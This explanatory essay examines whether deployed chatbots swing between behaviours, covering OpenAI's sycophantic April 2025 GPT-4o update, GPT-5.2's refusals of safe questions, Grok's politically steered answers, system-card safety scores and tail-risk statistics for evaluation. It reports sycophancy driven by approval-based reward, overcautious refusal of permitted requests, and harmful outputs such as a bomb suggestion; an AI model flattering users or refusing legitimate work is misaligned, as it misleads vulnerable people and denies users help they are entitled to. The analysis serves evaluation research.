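The defenders are right about arbitrary data. Liang and colleagues don't dispute this. They say that researchers adopted long-run coverage largely to avoid assumptions, and that those willing to make some can get stronger guarantees. But the nine-and-one method meets the long-run standard as well as ACI does, so the guarantee can't be the main reason to trust ACI. The better reason is its record on real data, such as the 12 stocks, though that record is evidence only for conditions like those it covers.

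### Averages and peaks

Control engineers have another option, which is to limit the worst moment. Ho (2026), in *Consistent Model Chasing Is Minimax Optimal*, solves a small problem of this kind exactly. A system has a deviation x from its target, which starts at zero and changes by the rule

x(t+1) = a·x(t) + u(t) + w(t)

The controller chooses the correction u. An adversary chooses the disturbance w, which lies between −1 and 1, and the constant a, which lies between −Δ and Δ. The control is *adaptive* because the controller doesn't know a and has to learn it while the system runs. Ho judges a controller by its *peak*, the largest deviation the adversary can force at any time.

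The lowest peak any controller can guarantee is 1 + Δ. The adversary can first push x from 0 to 1. Because x was zero, a had no effect on that step, so the controller has learned nothing about it. Whatever correction the controller chooses, the adversary can then pick an extreme value of a and a disturbance of size 1 that both push x in the same direction as the correction. If Δ is 5, the deviation reaches at least 6.

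Ho's controller keeps track of the values of a that fit the data so far and acts as if the middle one were true. The deviation never exceeds 1 + Δ, because any large jump also rules out many values of a. After the worst jump, only one value is left, and the deviation never exceeds 1 again.

Ho then shows that a time average can rank controllers badly because it spreads rare large deviations over many good steps. One controller follows the best rule but also makes deliberate test pushes at steps 2, 4, 8 and so on, each stronger than the last. Apart from a fixed number of bad steps near the start, each push causes at most three steps with a deviation noticeably above 1. A run of a million steps contains about 20 pushes, so the share of bad steps approaches zero while the peak deviation grows without limit.

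The best controller can also score badly on average. With Δ at 5, the adversary can set a to 1, push the deviation to 1/6 and then do nothing. This deviation is too small to rule out any value of a, so the controller keeps acting as if a were 0, applies no correction and leaves the deviation at 1/6 forever. A controller given the value of a would remove the deviation in one step, so the total excess deviation grows steadily even though the peak is only 1/6. Ho concludes that regret is the wrong criterion for safety against an adversary. For a system in which small lasting deviations also do harm, the example equally shows that measuring the peak is not enough by itself.

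The exact result covers a single number that the controller observes perfectly and can correct by any amount without penalty. Ho leaves open the exact answer for systems with several dimensions. The result also assumes that a is constant. If a could change at every step, no controller could guarantee a finite peak once Δ is 1 or more, because what it had learned about a would not apply to the next step.

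## Have AI systems in use been seen to swing back and forth?

Safety training and conformal prediction have numerical targets and thousands of measurements. Outsiders rarely have either for a commercial chatbot, because developers change the models every few weeks or months and publish most test scores only at launches. Two chatbots have still seemed to swing in public. Between April 2025 and March 2026, users complained that OpenAI's ChatGPT was too flattering, then too cold, then too preachy. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, repeatedly rewrote the instructions that guide its chatbot Grok's political answers.

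### The flattering update of April 2025

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to please users at the expense of honest or useful answers. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day.

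The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran *offline evaluations*, which test a model on prepared prompts before release. The results generally looked good, but no evaluation in the launch process measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small group of users gets the new version and the company compares their behaviour with everyone else's. The update did better on totals such as thumbs-up ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and how much people used the product. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update on the basis of the test results.

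The A/B test was a weak check because it relied partly on the same kind of rating that the training had rewarded. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them, whether or not its answers are better. Averaging weakened the check further. If 95 users in 100 enjoy a little flattery and the model encourages the other five, who are in some kind of crisis, to pursue a disastrous plan, the average rating still goes up.

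The full distribution of ratings might not have revealed the problem either, since the five users may have liked their answers too. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the rollback, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI would have needed to measure something other than approval to find that kind of harm. It has since promised to let testers' impressions block a launch even when the A/B results look good.

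### Colder, warmer, then preachy

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and announced that it would retire its older models. Tangermann's *OpenAI Announces That It’s Making GPT-5 More Sycophantic After User Backlash* reports that users attached to GPT-4o found its successor cold and its answers short. Just over 24 hours later, OpenAI said it would bring GPT-4o back. Later that month it made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier", with small touches such as "Good question". It said internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy.

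Those tests missed some things that mattered, and OpenAI later ran two new evaluations on the version of 15 August, probably the warmer one. They measure the share of answers that follow OpenAI's rules, according to an automated grader, in conversations chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the 15 August version scored 0.273 on conversations with signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and 0.507 on unhealthy emotional attachment to ChatGPT. An update on 3 October raised these scores to 0.926 and 0.976. The comparison leaves out the colder GPT-5 of early August, so it can't show whether the added warmth had lowered the 15 August version's scores.

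OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational, on 12 November. ("Instant" models are the quick-answering ones that most people use in ChatGPT.) Its mental-health score fell to 0.883, from 0.944 for the October version, and its emotional-reliance score fell to 0.945 from 0.986, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives GPT-5.2 Instant, released on 11 December, a mental-health score of 0.995. That model scored lower than GPT-5.1 on hateful content (0.802 against 0.897) and on resisting *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to defeat safety training (0.878 against 0.976). OpenAI attributes some of the drop on jailbreaks to grading errors.

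By March 2026 the complaints were about too much caution. *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for the model, acknowledges that its predecessor, GPT-5.2 Instant, sometimes refused safe questions, sounded preachy and could feel "cringe". In one of its examples, a user asks for help with the trajectory of a very long archery shot. GPT-5.2 first explains at length what it can't help with, while GPT-5.3 starts with the physics.

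GPT-5.2 was too strict on some topics but too permissive about sexual text. In December, OpenAI had observed that the model refused fewer requests for such text than earlier models did, and had added separate filters to compensate.

### What the published scores show

OpenAI publishes safety scores for new models in reports called system cards. The table combines scores from the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (March 2026) and the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026). Each cell gives the March score, then the May score. Higher scores are better. The last three rows come from long simulated conversations.

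| Category | GPT-5.1 Instant | GPT-5.2 Instant | GPT-5.3 Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent wrongdoing | 0.962 / 0.921 | 0.965 / 0.959 | 0.926 / 0.925 |
| Nonviolent wrongdoing | 0.656 / 0.907 | 0.832 / 0.947 | 0.921 / 0.927 |
| Self-harm | 0.874 / 0.836 | 0.923 / 0.936 | 0.895 / 0.884 |
| Sexual content | 0.930 / 0.932 | 0.926 / 0.940 | 0.866 / 0.857 |
| Extremism | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.979 / 0.981 | 0.981 / 1.000 |
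| Hate | 0.959 / 0.923 | 0.851 / 0.852 | 0.868 / 0.904 |
| Graphic violence | 0.889 / 0.844 | 0.852 / 0.766 | 0.781 / 0.867 |
| Self-harm, long | 0.845 / 0.842 | 0.920 / 0.976 | 0.911 / 0.924 |
| Mental health, long | 0.832 / 0.818 | 1.000 / 1.000 | 0.985 / 1.000 |
| Emotional reliance, long | 0.945 / 0.976 | 0.952 / 0.992 | 0.992 / 0.995 |

OpenAI reported in March that GPT-5.3 had regressed on sexual content compared with both earlier models, and on self-harm compared with GPT-5.2. The May scores show the same falls. The self-harm scores seem to swing slightly across the three models, rising with GPT-5.2 and falling partway back with GPT-5.3.

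Chance could explain that pattern, though. If three numbers come in random order, the second is the highest or lowest two times out of three, so we would expect six or seven of the ten rows to reverse direction at GPT-5.2 by chance alone. Six rows do so in the March scores and eight in the May scores.

The models' ranking also depends on which tests are averaged. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 performed better on average than GPT-5.1 and worse than GPT-5.2. A simple mean of the March card's eight single-answer categories (the first seven rows and a biology test on which every model scored 1.000) puts GPT-5.3 last at 0.905, behind GPT-5.1 at 0.909 and GPT-5.2 at 0.916. Adding the three long-conversation tests moves GPT-5.3 above GPT-5.1.

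OpenAI also said that, when it tested GPT-5.3 with real users, it "did not observe an increase in undesirable responses for self-harm". This is consistent with the lower score, because the prepared tests focus on the hardest conversations, while an online test mostly samples ordinary ones. A model can get worse in the hardest conversations while its average in ordinary use hardly changes.

An online test can also miss a real increase in undesirable responses. OpenAI acknowledged in November that its online measurements have wide error bars, because such responses are very rare and the A/B tests are small. Suppose the old model gives one undesirable response in 10,000 conversations and the new one gives two, and each handles 50,000 conversations in the test. The expected counts are 5 and 10, but the difference between the counts has a standard deviation of nearly 4, so the test could easily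 miss the doubling.

### Later releases and changing tests

In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, scored lower than GPT-5.3 on graphic violence (0.703, down from 0.867) and sexual content (0.806, down from 0.857). Both declines were statistically significant. Two updates and a new model followed within about three months. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card from August, compares all of these versions on one set of tests. The table shows five of the card's eight single-answer categories, and the last row is a simple mean of all eight.

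| Category | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant | May update | June update | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.888 | 0.836 | 0.989 | 0.970 | 0.914 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 | 0.829 | 0.991 | 0.939 | 0.922 |
| Graphic violence | 0.812 | 0.604 | 0.797 | 0.827 | 0.765 |
| Self-harm | 0.846 | 0.844 | 0.875 | 0.937 | 0.934 |
| Hate | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.965 | 0.982 |
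| Mean of eight | 0.900 | 0.864 | 0.942 | 0.942 | 0.922 |

The May and June updates have the same mean, but individual categories changed. Self-harm rose by 0.062 and graphic violence by 0.030, while sexual content involving minors fell by 0.052 and hate by 0.035. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since OpenAI reports significance only for the comparison between the June update and GPT-5.6.

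The scores for sexual content and graphic violence come closest to a swing. Both fell, recovered sharply and fell again, and OpenAI found the last fall significant for both. But five versions are very few. OpenAI also tests the models without the additional filters it uses in ChatGPT, so the scores don't show how much of this movement reached users. As it had in March, OpenAI also reported a lower score on self-harm, this time in long conversations (from 0.967 to 0.901), and said its online tests showed no increase in undesirable responses.

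The cards shouldn't be joined into one longer series, because the same model can score differently from one card to the next. GPT-5.5's hate score was 0.827 in May and 1.000 in August. On graphic violence, GPT-5.2 scored higher than GPT-5.3 in March but lower in May. The emotional-reliance score for the 15 August version of GPT-5 rose from 0.507 in the October card to 0.688 in the November card, a larger change than most of those between releases. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and prompts change over time, and that readers shouldn't compare scores from different cards.

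The models may also change while keeping the same name. OpenAI retests the latest version of each older model for every new card and says it is "continually iterating" on them. Some tests also seem small. In the text-only tests of the May and August cards, every extremism score is a multiple of 1/53, which suggests a set of 53 conversations. In a set that size, changing three answers would move the score by 0.057. Grading is another source of error. When GPT-5.5's larger version got a hate score of 0.868, OpenAI traced the result to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

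An older study shows that a test can badly mislead someone comparing two versions of a model. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 whether 500 numbers were prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor then pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. The March version of GPT-4 called almost any number prime and the June version called almost any number composite, so mainly the default guess had changed. In a later edition of the study, which also included composite numbers, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June. Narayanan and Kapoor also objected to a coding test in which the June version lost marks for putting formatting symbols around code that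 might have run without them.

Outsiders have published little that could be used to check OpenAI's own scores over this whole period. Kirgis and colleagues' two tests of ChatGPT-5 are independent evidence of change, but they cover only two months.

### Grok's political answers

Grok answers questions in public on Musk's social network, X. Musk has sometimes objected to its answers and promised to change them. WUSF (2025), a Florida public radio station, describes one case where a user asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok answered "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk said he would fix it by morning. The new answer was low fertility rates, which Musk himself is concerned about.

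The New York Times examined such changes systematically in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. To recreate Grok's earlier behaviour, they used the system prompts that xAI had given it on different dates.

FlowingData, a blog about statistics and charts, quotes the main result. By 11 July 2025, xAI's updates had moved answers to the right on more than half the questions, especially those about government and the economy, and to the left on about a third, mostly those about social issues such as abortion and discrimination.

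Those movements partly cancel in a single score. If 21 of the 41 answers moved right and 14 moved left, the net shift is 7 answers, although 35 changed. The published summary doesn't include how far each answer moved, so a net score that measured distance might be larger or smaller. It still wouldn't show that Grok had moved in opposite directions on different subjects.

xAI changed Grok's system prompt back and forth within about ten days. By 6 July xAI had told Grok to give "politically incorrect" answers. In mid-May Grok had declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, but with the new prompt it named the left. Within days Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", and xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction. On 11 July xAI introduced a new prompt telling Grok not to blindly trust secondary sources such as the mainstream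 media. On 15 July, The Decoder reports, xAI brought back an earlier prompt that again allowed politically incorrect answers.

The Times could isolate the effect of the prompts by asking the same questions and changing only the instructions. A version of Grok for businesses that runs without those instructions gave much more neutral answers, which also suggests that the prompts were the cause. However, replaying an old prompt may not reproduce exactly what people saw at the time, because xAI may have changed the underlying model since.

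### Does the word "oscillation" fit?

There is a reasonable case that ChatGPT's behaviour oscillated. OpenAI heard that its model was too flattering, and its next major model struck many users as cold. OpenAI then added warmth, and in March 2026 it conceded that a later model could come across as overbearing. That model's replacement refused less often, and the self-harm score fell. This looks like the moderation company's feedback loop when the gain is too high.

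A history of complaints and fixes would suggest swinging back and forth almost regardless of what the model did, because each fix by definition moves the model away from what people complained about. Hardly anybody posts to report that a chatbot's tone is about right, so there is little record of the periods when the model was near its target. OpenAI has published no score for warmth or sycophancy across these releases that could fill the gaps.

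The complaints also concern different behaviours. Flattery, warmth, unnecessary refusals, care for people in distress and tolerance of sexual content can all change independently. GPT-5.2, for example, was strict in some ways and permissive in others. Choosing a different behaviour for each release can make almost any sequence of updates look like a swing back and forth. OpenAI ran the same kind of mental health test on four versions, and the scores were 0.251, 0.944, 0.883 and 0.995, which is one large improvement followed by small changes.

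Grok's record shows more clearly how its instructions changed than how its answers did. xAI added an instruction to be politically incorrect, removed it and then restored it. That is a reversal, but it covers at most one and a half cycles. xAI removed the instruction because of a scandal, and nothing suggests that it was responding to a measurement. The summaries of the Times's results stop at 11 July, before xAI restored the instruction, so they don't show whether the answers swung back too.

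The target may also have moved at both companies. Musk said he wanted different answers. OpenAI set out to reduce refusals in March 2026, and its safety policies change from one system card to the next. A system that perfectly follows a target from 40 to 60 and back to 40 swings by 20 points, but its deviation is always zero. Behaviour that reverses because the company changed its target needs a different remedy from behaviour that overshoots a fixed target, because gentler corrections would only make the system slower to follow its instructions.

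It is therefore safer to call both histories "repeated correction" than "oscillation". The best evidence of a regular swing in a commercial model is still the daily rhythm that Tschisgale and Wulff measured in GPT-4o, which appeared without any update.

### A cycle that researchers can reproduce

Language models can fall into short cycles when they work repeatedly on their own output. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, asked models to paraphrase a text and then paraphrase each new version, for 15 rounds. They used 1,000 English sentences with eight models and 400 Chinese sentences with four. The wording mostly alternated between two versions. In an example about the US Senate, the filibuster is "a safeguard to prevent" something in the seventh round, "a protection to stop" it in the eighth and "a safeguard to prevent" it again in the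 ninth.

They measured this by comparing each text with the one two rounds earlier:

two-step score = 1 − average difference between texts two rounds apart

The difference is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one text into the other, scaled from 0 for identical texts to 1 for completely different ones. Scores on the English sentences included 0.60 for Llama 3 70B, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.86 for Qwen2.5 7B. In a related test on paragraphs, a direct paraphrase differed from its source by 0.68, which would correspond to a score of only 0.32.

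A high score doesn't prove a cycle, because a text that stopped changing would also score 1. Comparing every round with every other gives better evidence. The even-numbered rounds resembled one another, as did the odd-numbered rounds, but the two groups differed.

The cycle was hard to break. It persisted under random switching among four prompts and alternation among four models. More random word choice made the texts differ more, but the pattern remained until the texts became nonsense. Prompting for more varied grammar reduced the score from 0.80 to 0.67. When Wang and colleagues altered 5% of the text after each round, replacing words with synonyms lowered the score only from 0.77 to 0.73, while swapping words around lowered it to 0.62.

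Part of the effect comes from the set-up. In the main experiment, the model produced ten candidates in each round and passed on the most probable one, which favours familiar wording. Picking a candidate at random weakened the cycle. Similar cycles appeared when models repeatedly polished or clarified a text, or translated it back and forth. Translation has to alternate between two languages, so the alternation itself is not evidence of a cycle, but the wording also came back almost unchanged, with a score of 0.87.

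Nothing in this loop corrects an error, and the text has no target to overshoot. The model also stays the same, and only its input changes. The results therefore don't show that updates to ChatGPT or Grok would make them cycle. They are still strong evidence that a loop can drive a cycle, because Wang and colleagues repeated the process on a thousand sentences and then changed the loop itself. When they gave the model the two most recent versions and asked for one that differed from both, the cycle lengthened from two rounds to three.

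## Which measures should stand beside the mean, and when is the mean enough?

OpenAI's May and June 2026 updates had the same mean safety score, but the June update did better on self-harm and worse on sexual content involving minors. Anyone choosing between them would need other measures besides the mean, and the most helpful ones depend on the decision.

### Measures of spread and of the worst results

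In an invented example, graders score the harm that two chatbots do on the same 100 prompts. The *steady* chatbot scores 1 on every prompt. The *uneven* chatbot scores 50 on two prompts and 0 on the other 98. For measures that need a limit, the table uses 5.

| Measure | Steady | Uneven | A decision it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 1 | Estimating total harm |
| Standard deviation | 0 | 7 | Planning around how much results vary |
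| 95th percentile | 1 | 0 | Promising a standard of service to most users |
| Share of results above the limit | 0% | 2% | Enforcing a limit that no answer should break |
| Mean positive part above the limit | 0 | 0.9 | Limiting violations when their size matters |
| Tail average, worst 5% | 1 | 20 | Judging whether the worst cases are tolerable |
| Mean of the worst subgroup | 1 | 10 | Checking that no group bears most of the harm |

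The standard deviation separates the two chatbots, but it counts unusually good results in the same way as unusually bad ones.

A *quantile* is the value that a stated share of results don't exceed; for the 95th percentile, that share is 95%. The 95th percentile suits a promise such as a response time that 95% of users will get. But it doesn't show how large the results above the cut-off are. The uneven chatbot scores better than the steady one on this measure, and its 95th percentile would still be 0 if its two bad answers caused harm of 5,000.

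The share of results above a limit does count those two answers, but it treats a harm of 6 the same as a harm of 50. The mean positive part accounts for the size of each violation, but it treats one answer that exceeds the limit by 45 the same as 45 answers that exceed it by 1.

The *tail average*, also called conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the mean of a stated share of outcomes, taken from the worst end. The uneven chatbot's worst five results are two 50s and three 0s, which average 20. The average changes with the share, and would be 50 for the worst two results and 10 for the worst ten.

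The last row assumes that both harmful answers came from a group of ten prompts about medicines, and that the evaluator sorted the prompts by subject. An evaluator who sorted them by length might have missed the problem. The tail average offers some protection against such a miss. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) draws on earlier work that interprets the tail average as the worst mean any subgroup of a given size could have. The uneven chatbot's worst ten results average 10, so no group of ten prompts can have a higher mean, however the evaluator sorts them.

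When a system can miss its target on either side, *time in range* is often easier to interpret. It is the share of time that the measured value spends inside an acceptable band. With a band from 45 to 55, system A from the 26-week example is in range every week, and B, C and D never are. Time above and time below the band are also needed, because too many refusals and too few do different kinds of harm. These three measures together still can't distinguish B, C and D from one another, which requires a measure that uses the order of the weeks.

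### Comparing whole distributions

The evaluator has to choose what share of outcomes a tail average covers, and that choice can affect which system looks better. *Stochastic dominance* avoids the choice by comparing whole distributions.

One system dominates another at *first order* if its results are at least as good at every percentile. Anyone who prefers less harm should then prefer that system. Neither chatbot dominates the other in this way, because the uneven one does more harm at the 99th percentile and less at the median.

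*Second-order* dominance requires one system's tail average to be at least as good as the other's for every share of results, from the single worst to all of them. The uneven chatbot's averages over its worst 1, 5, 50 and 100 results are 50, 20, 2 and 1. The steady chatbot's average is always 1, so it dominates. Every risk-averse person, meaning anyone who regards each extra unit of harm as at least as bad as the one before, should then choose the steady chatbot. Such a person's harm curve bends upwards, as in Jensen's inequality.

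If the two bad answers each did 40 units of harm instead of 50, the uneven chatbot's mean would fall to 0.8 and neither system would dominate. Someone would then have to decide how much extra average harm to accept to avoid the worst cases.

Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues (2023) applied these comparisons to language models in *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models*. They warn that the usual summary, the mean and standard deviation, can contradict second-order dominance. Suppose one chatbot does harm 10 on every prompt, while another does harm 10 on 90 of 100 prompts and none on the other ten. The second is never worse. But a developer who penalised spread by adding the standard deviation to the mean would score the first at 10 and the second at 9 + 3 = 12, and would wrongly choose the first.

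Real distributions rarely satisfy either kind of dominance exactly. Nitsure and colleagues therefore measure how far each model falls short of dominating the others, and rank the models by the average shortfall. They combined eight automatic quality scores into one number per answer, then compared 12 models on 5,000 instructions. The percentile curves gave no clear order, but the tail averages ranked the models more clearly.

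Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common leaderboard measure, but close to last in the other rankings. A win rate counts how often a model beats its rivals and ignores how badly it loses. Because a win rate doesn't average the scores themselves, Flan-T5's result is stronger evidence against win rates than against means. In a second test, on toxic language from five models, the first-order and second-order rankings mostly agreed, so paying more attention to the tail changed little.

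### Why an error bar doesn't show the spread

Evaluators often publish a mean with an error bar, which a reader could easily mistake for the spread in the system's behaviour. The error bar shows how uncertain the mean is. It usually comes from the *standard error*, which for independent results is

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √(number of results)

If the 100 prompts are a random sample, the uneven chatbot's standard error is 7/10 = 0.7. With 10,000 prompts, the standard error would fall to about 0.07, but the standard deviation would still be about 7. The evaluator would be much surer that the average harm is 1, but the chatbot would still cause a harm of 50 on about 2% of prompts.

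Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends that evaluators report the standard error with every score. The score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% confidence interval for the average over all the questions the test might have included.

The simple formula gives too small a standard error when questions come in related groups, such as several questions about one passage of text. Suppose a test has ten questions on each of 100 passages, and a model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. The test then has only 100 independent results, not 1,000, and the true standard error is √10, or about 3.2, times what the formula gives. Anthropic found popular tests where the corrected standard error was over three times the simple one. It advises evaluators to calculate *clustered* standard errors, which treat each passage, rather than each question, as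 the unit. The same problem arises when an evaluator makes many prompts from one template.

Comparing two models question by question reduces the standard error of the difference between their scores, because models tend to get the same questions right. Anthropic reports correlations between 0.3 and 0.7 for leading models. If both models' scores are equally spread out, correlations in this range make the standard error 16% to 45% smaller than if the scores were unrelated.

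Anthropic also suggests asking each question several times and averaging the scores, which removes some of the randomness from the result. This is good advice for estimating a mean, but users experience some of that randomness, and an evaluator who keeps only the averages can no longer calculate pass^k or any other measure of consistency.

### Guarantees about quantiles and tails

A developer who tests a sample of prompts usually wants to make a claim about all the prompts the system will receive. Snell and colleagues' method, *quantile risk control*, supports such claims about the tail as well as the mean. It sorts the losses from a test sample from smallest to largest. The 95th of 100 sorted losses is probably near the true 95th percentile, but with bad luck it might be only the 90th. The method therefore assigns each loss a percentile low enough that, in say 95% of samples, none of the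 assigned percentiles is higher than the true one. Beyond the largest observed loss, it assumes the worst possible loss.

The result is a curve that lies above the true quantiles with 95% confidence. A developer can use it to bound the mean, any percentile or any tail average, and a regulator can ask for a different measure later without a new test. The guarantee holds for any model and any distribution of losses, provided the test cases are independent draws from the conditions the system will face in use. That assumption fails if users change what they ask or attackers search for weak points.

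Tail guarantees are also looser than guarantees for the mean. In a test on labelling objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1, the best guarantee for the mean was 0.055, when the actual mean was 0.048. The best guarantee for the tail average was 0.419, about twice the actual value of 0.207.

Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2023), in *Prompt Risk Control*, used the method to choose a chatbot's system prompt. They had 20 candidates and 3,500 test questions, and wanted 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers would score no more than 0.05 for toxicity. The candidate with the highest average helpfulness score broke this limit. With that prompt, the chatbot's answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity suggested a bomb to someone who wanted to sabotage a roller coaster. With the best prompt that passed the test, the chatbot refused the same request.

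The example is vivid, but it mixes two issues because the average is for helpfulness and the limit is for toxicity. A developer who checked average toxicity might also have rejected the first prompt. The limit also doesn't restrict the worst 7.5% of answers, which are likely to include the most dangerous ones.

Zollo and colleagues also show that a guarantee can fail when test conditions don't match use. They calculated a bound on median toxicity from ordinary questions and then applied it to a collection of deliberately harmful ones. The bound was 0.00078 and the actual median was 0.00083, so the guarantee narrowly failed. A corrected version gives more weight to ordinary questions that resemble the harmful ones. This bound held, but at 0.01541 it was nearly 19 times the actual median. The correction also needs a sample of the new questions in advance, which isn't available for attacks that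 haven't happened yet.

### A confident limit on an average

A safety guarantee can have high confidence and still concern only the mean. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a guarantee to Safe RLHF, the training method that limits a language model's average cost. Their version, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside and trains on the rest under a stricter limit than the real one. It then tests the trained model on the prompts it set aside and calculates

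upper bound = average cost + t × standard error

where t comes from a standard statistical table and is about 1.28 for 90% confidence. If the upper bound is at or below zero, the method releases the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can keep the old model.

The chance of releasing a model whose true average cost is above the limit is then at most 10%. This assumes that the test prompts are independent, that their average cost follows a bell curve closely enough, and that people send the same mix of prompts after release. The cost model also has to score harm accurately, since the guarantee covers only its scores.

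Even if all of this holds, the guarantee doesn't limit how many answers are unsafe. Suppose a model's costs follow a bell curve with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 10. If its average cost on 4,000 test prompts is −0.5, the upper bound is about −0.3 and the model passes. Yet 48% of its answers have a cost above zero, which Safe RLHF classifies as unsafe. With the same average on only 100 prompts, the upper bound would be +0.8 and the model would fail, even though its answers would be just as safe.

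HC-RLHF's training discourages spread somewhat, because its stricter limit includes a multiple of the standard deviation. But that multiple is meant to make the model pass the test, and it shrinks as the sample size grows. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiments, HC-RLHF gave fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF, according to their cost model. A developer who wanted a guarantee about individual answers would have to apply the test to the share of unsafe answers or to a tail average.

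### What a claim about rare failures costs

To check the 10% figure, Chittepu and colleagues ran HC-RLHF 30 times on a small model and never got an unsafe one. Thirty clean runs are only just enough. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean record solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. With 30 trials, the exact figure is 9.5%. The runs also used resampled data, so they may not have been fully independent. Every model passed the safety test, so the experiment provides no example of the test stopping an unsafe model.

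By the same rule, claiming that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts requires about 30,000 attempts without a failure, or about 47,000 in total if one fails. Measuring ordinary performance takes far fewer attempts. About 1,000 questions are enough to measure an 80% success rate to within 2.5 percentage points.

As with agents' tasks, repeating old prompts can't replace trying new ones. If one prompt in 1,000 reliably causes a failure, a random set of 300 prompts has a 74% chance of containing none that do. Running each prompt 100 times, for 30,000 attempts in total, doesn't change that chance.

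### What diabetes care learned from an average

Doctors have faced a similar problem with blood glucose, which swings through the day and does harm when it is too high or too low. For decades their main measure has been HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average glucose over the past two to three months. But a person who spends half the day at 50 milligrams per decilitre and half at 250 has the same average as someone who stays at 150, even though both 50 and 250 are dangerous. In *Beyond Hemoglobin A1c*, an interview study, one patient complains that glucose can go "up and down like a yo-yo" and still average out to a good score.

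Sensors that measure glucose every few minutes made other measures practical. In February 2019 an international panel agreed on targets for them, which Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019) published in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*. The panel objected that HbA1c gives no information about sudden highs and lows, or about how large and frequent the swings are. For most adults with diabetes, it recommended:

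- more than 70% of the time between 70 and 180
- less than 4% of the time below 70, and less than 1% below 54
- less than 25% of the time above 180, and less than 5% above 250

These targets limit highs and lows separately, so one can't offset the other. The panel allowed much more time above the range than below it and told doctors to reduce the lows first. For older and high-risk patients, it cut the time allowed below 70 mg/dL to 1% and lowered the target for time in range to 50%, accepting a worse average in exchange for fewer dangerous lows.

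*Personalized Hemoglobin A1c Shows Better Correlation with Mean Glucose* describes young Ugandans with type 1 diabetes. Half had a mean glucose above 250 mg/dL, and more than half spent at least 4% of their time below 70. The study concludes that mean glucose isn't useful in people whose levels fluctuate so widely. A doctor who saw only the high mean might prescribe more insulin and make the lows worse.

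HbA1c is an imperfect measure even of mean glucose. Anaemia, pregnancy and other conditions can distort the test, and *Discordance between mean glucose and time in range in relation to HbA1c* reports that mean glucose explained only 63% of the variation in HbA1c among adults with type 1 diabetes. Part of the case against HbA1c is therefore not an objection to averaging, and some of what the new sensors added was a better average.

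The panel also kept HbA1c. It was still the only measure that researchers had tested as a predictor of long-term complications by following patients forward in time. There was less evidence for time in range. In one reanalysis of an older trial, each 10-percentage-point fall in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease. But time in range and average glucose tend to move together, so this doesn't show that swings damage the eyes beyond the effect of a high average.

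The glucose precedent supports separate limits on each side of a target, with the stricter limit on the more dangerous side, but AI developers can't use it to decide where to set those limits. The panel could draw on years of evidence about which glucose levels harm people, and developers would need comparable evidence before they could say how far a refusal rate can safely move from its target.

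### When the mean is enough

The mean is enough when harms add up in proportion, like the running costs of systems A to D, and the same people bear the gains and the losses. A tail average can then mislead. Suppose we measure harm as the minutes of staff time a chatbot's mistakes waste at one company, and the steady chatbot wastes 1.5 minutes per prompt while the uneven one averages 1. The steady chatbot costs the company 50% more, but its tail average is far lower, at 1.5 minutes against 20. A manager who chose by the tail average would therefore pick the more expensive system.

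Either condition can fail. Losing 50 minutes at once could make somebody miss a deadline. If the units are injuries to different patients, sparing 98 of them a small harm doesn't compensate the two who suffered a large one. This objection motivates RePO.

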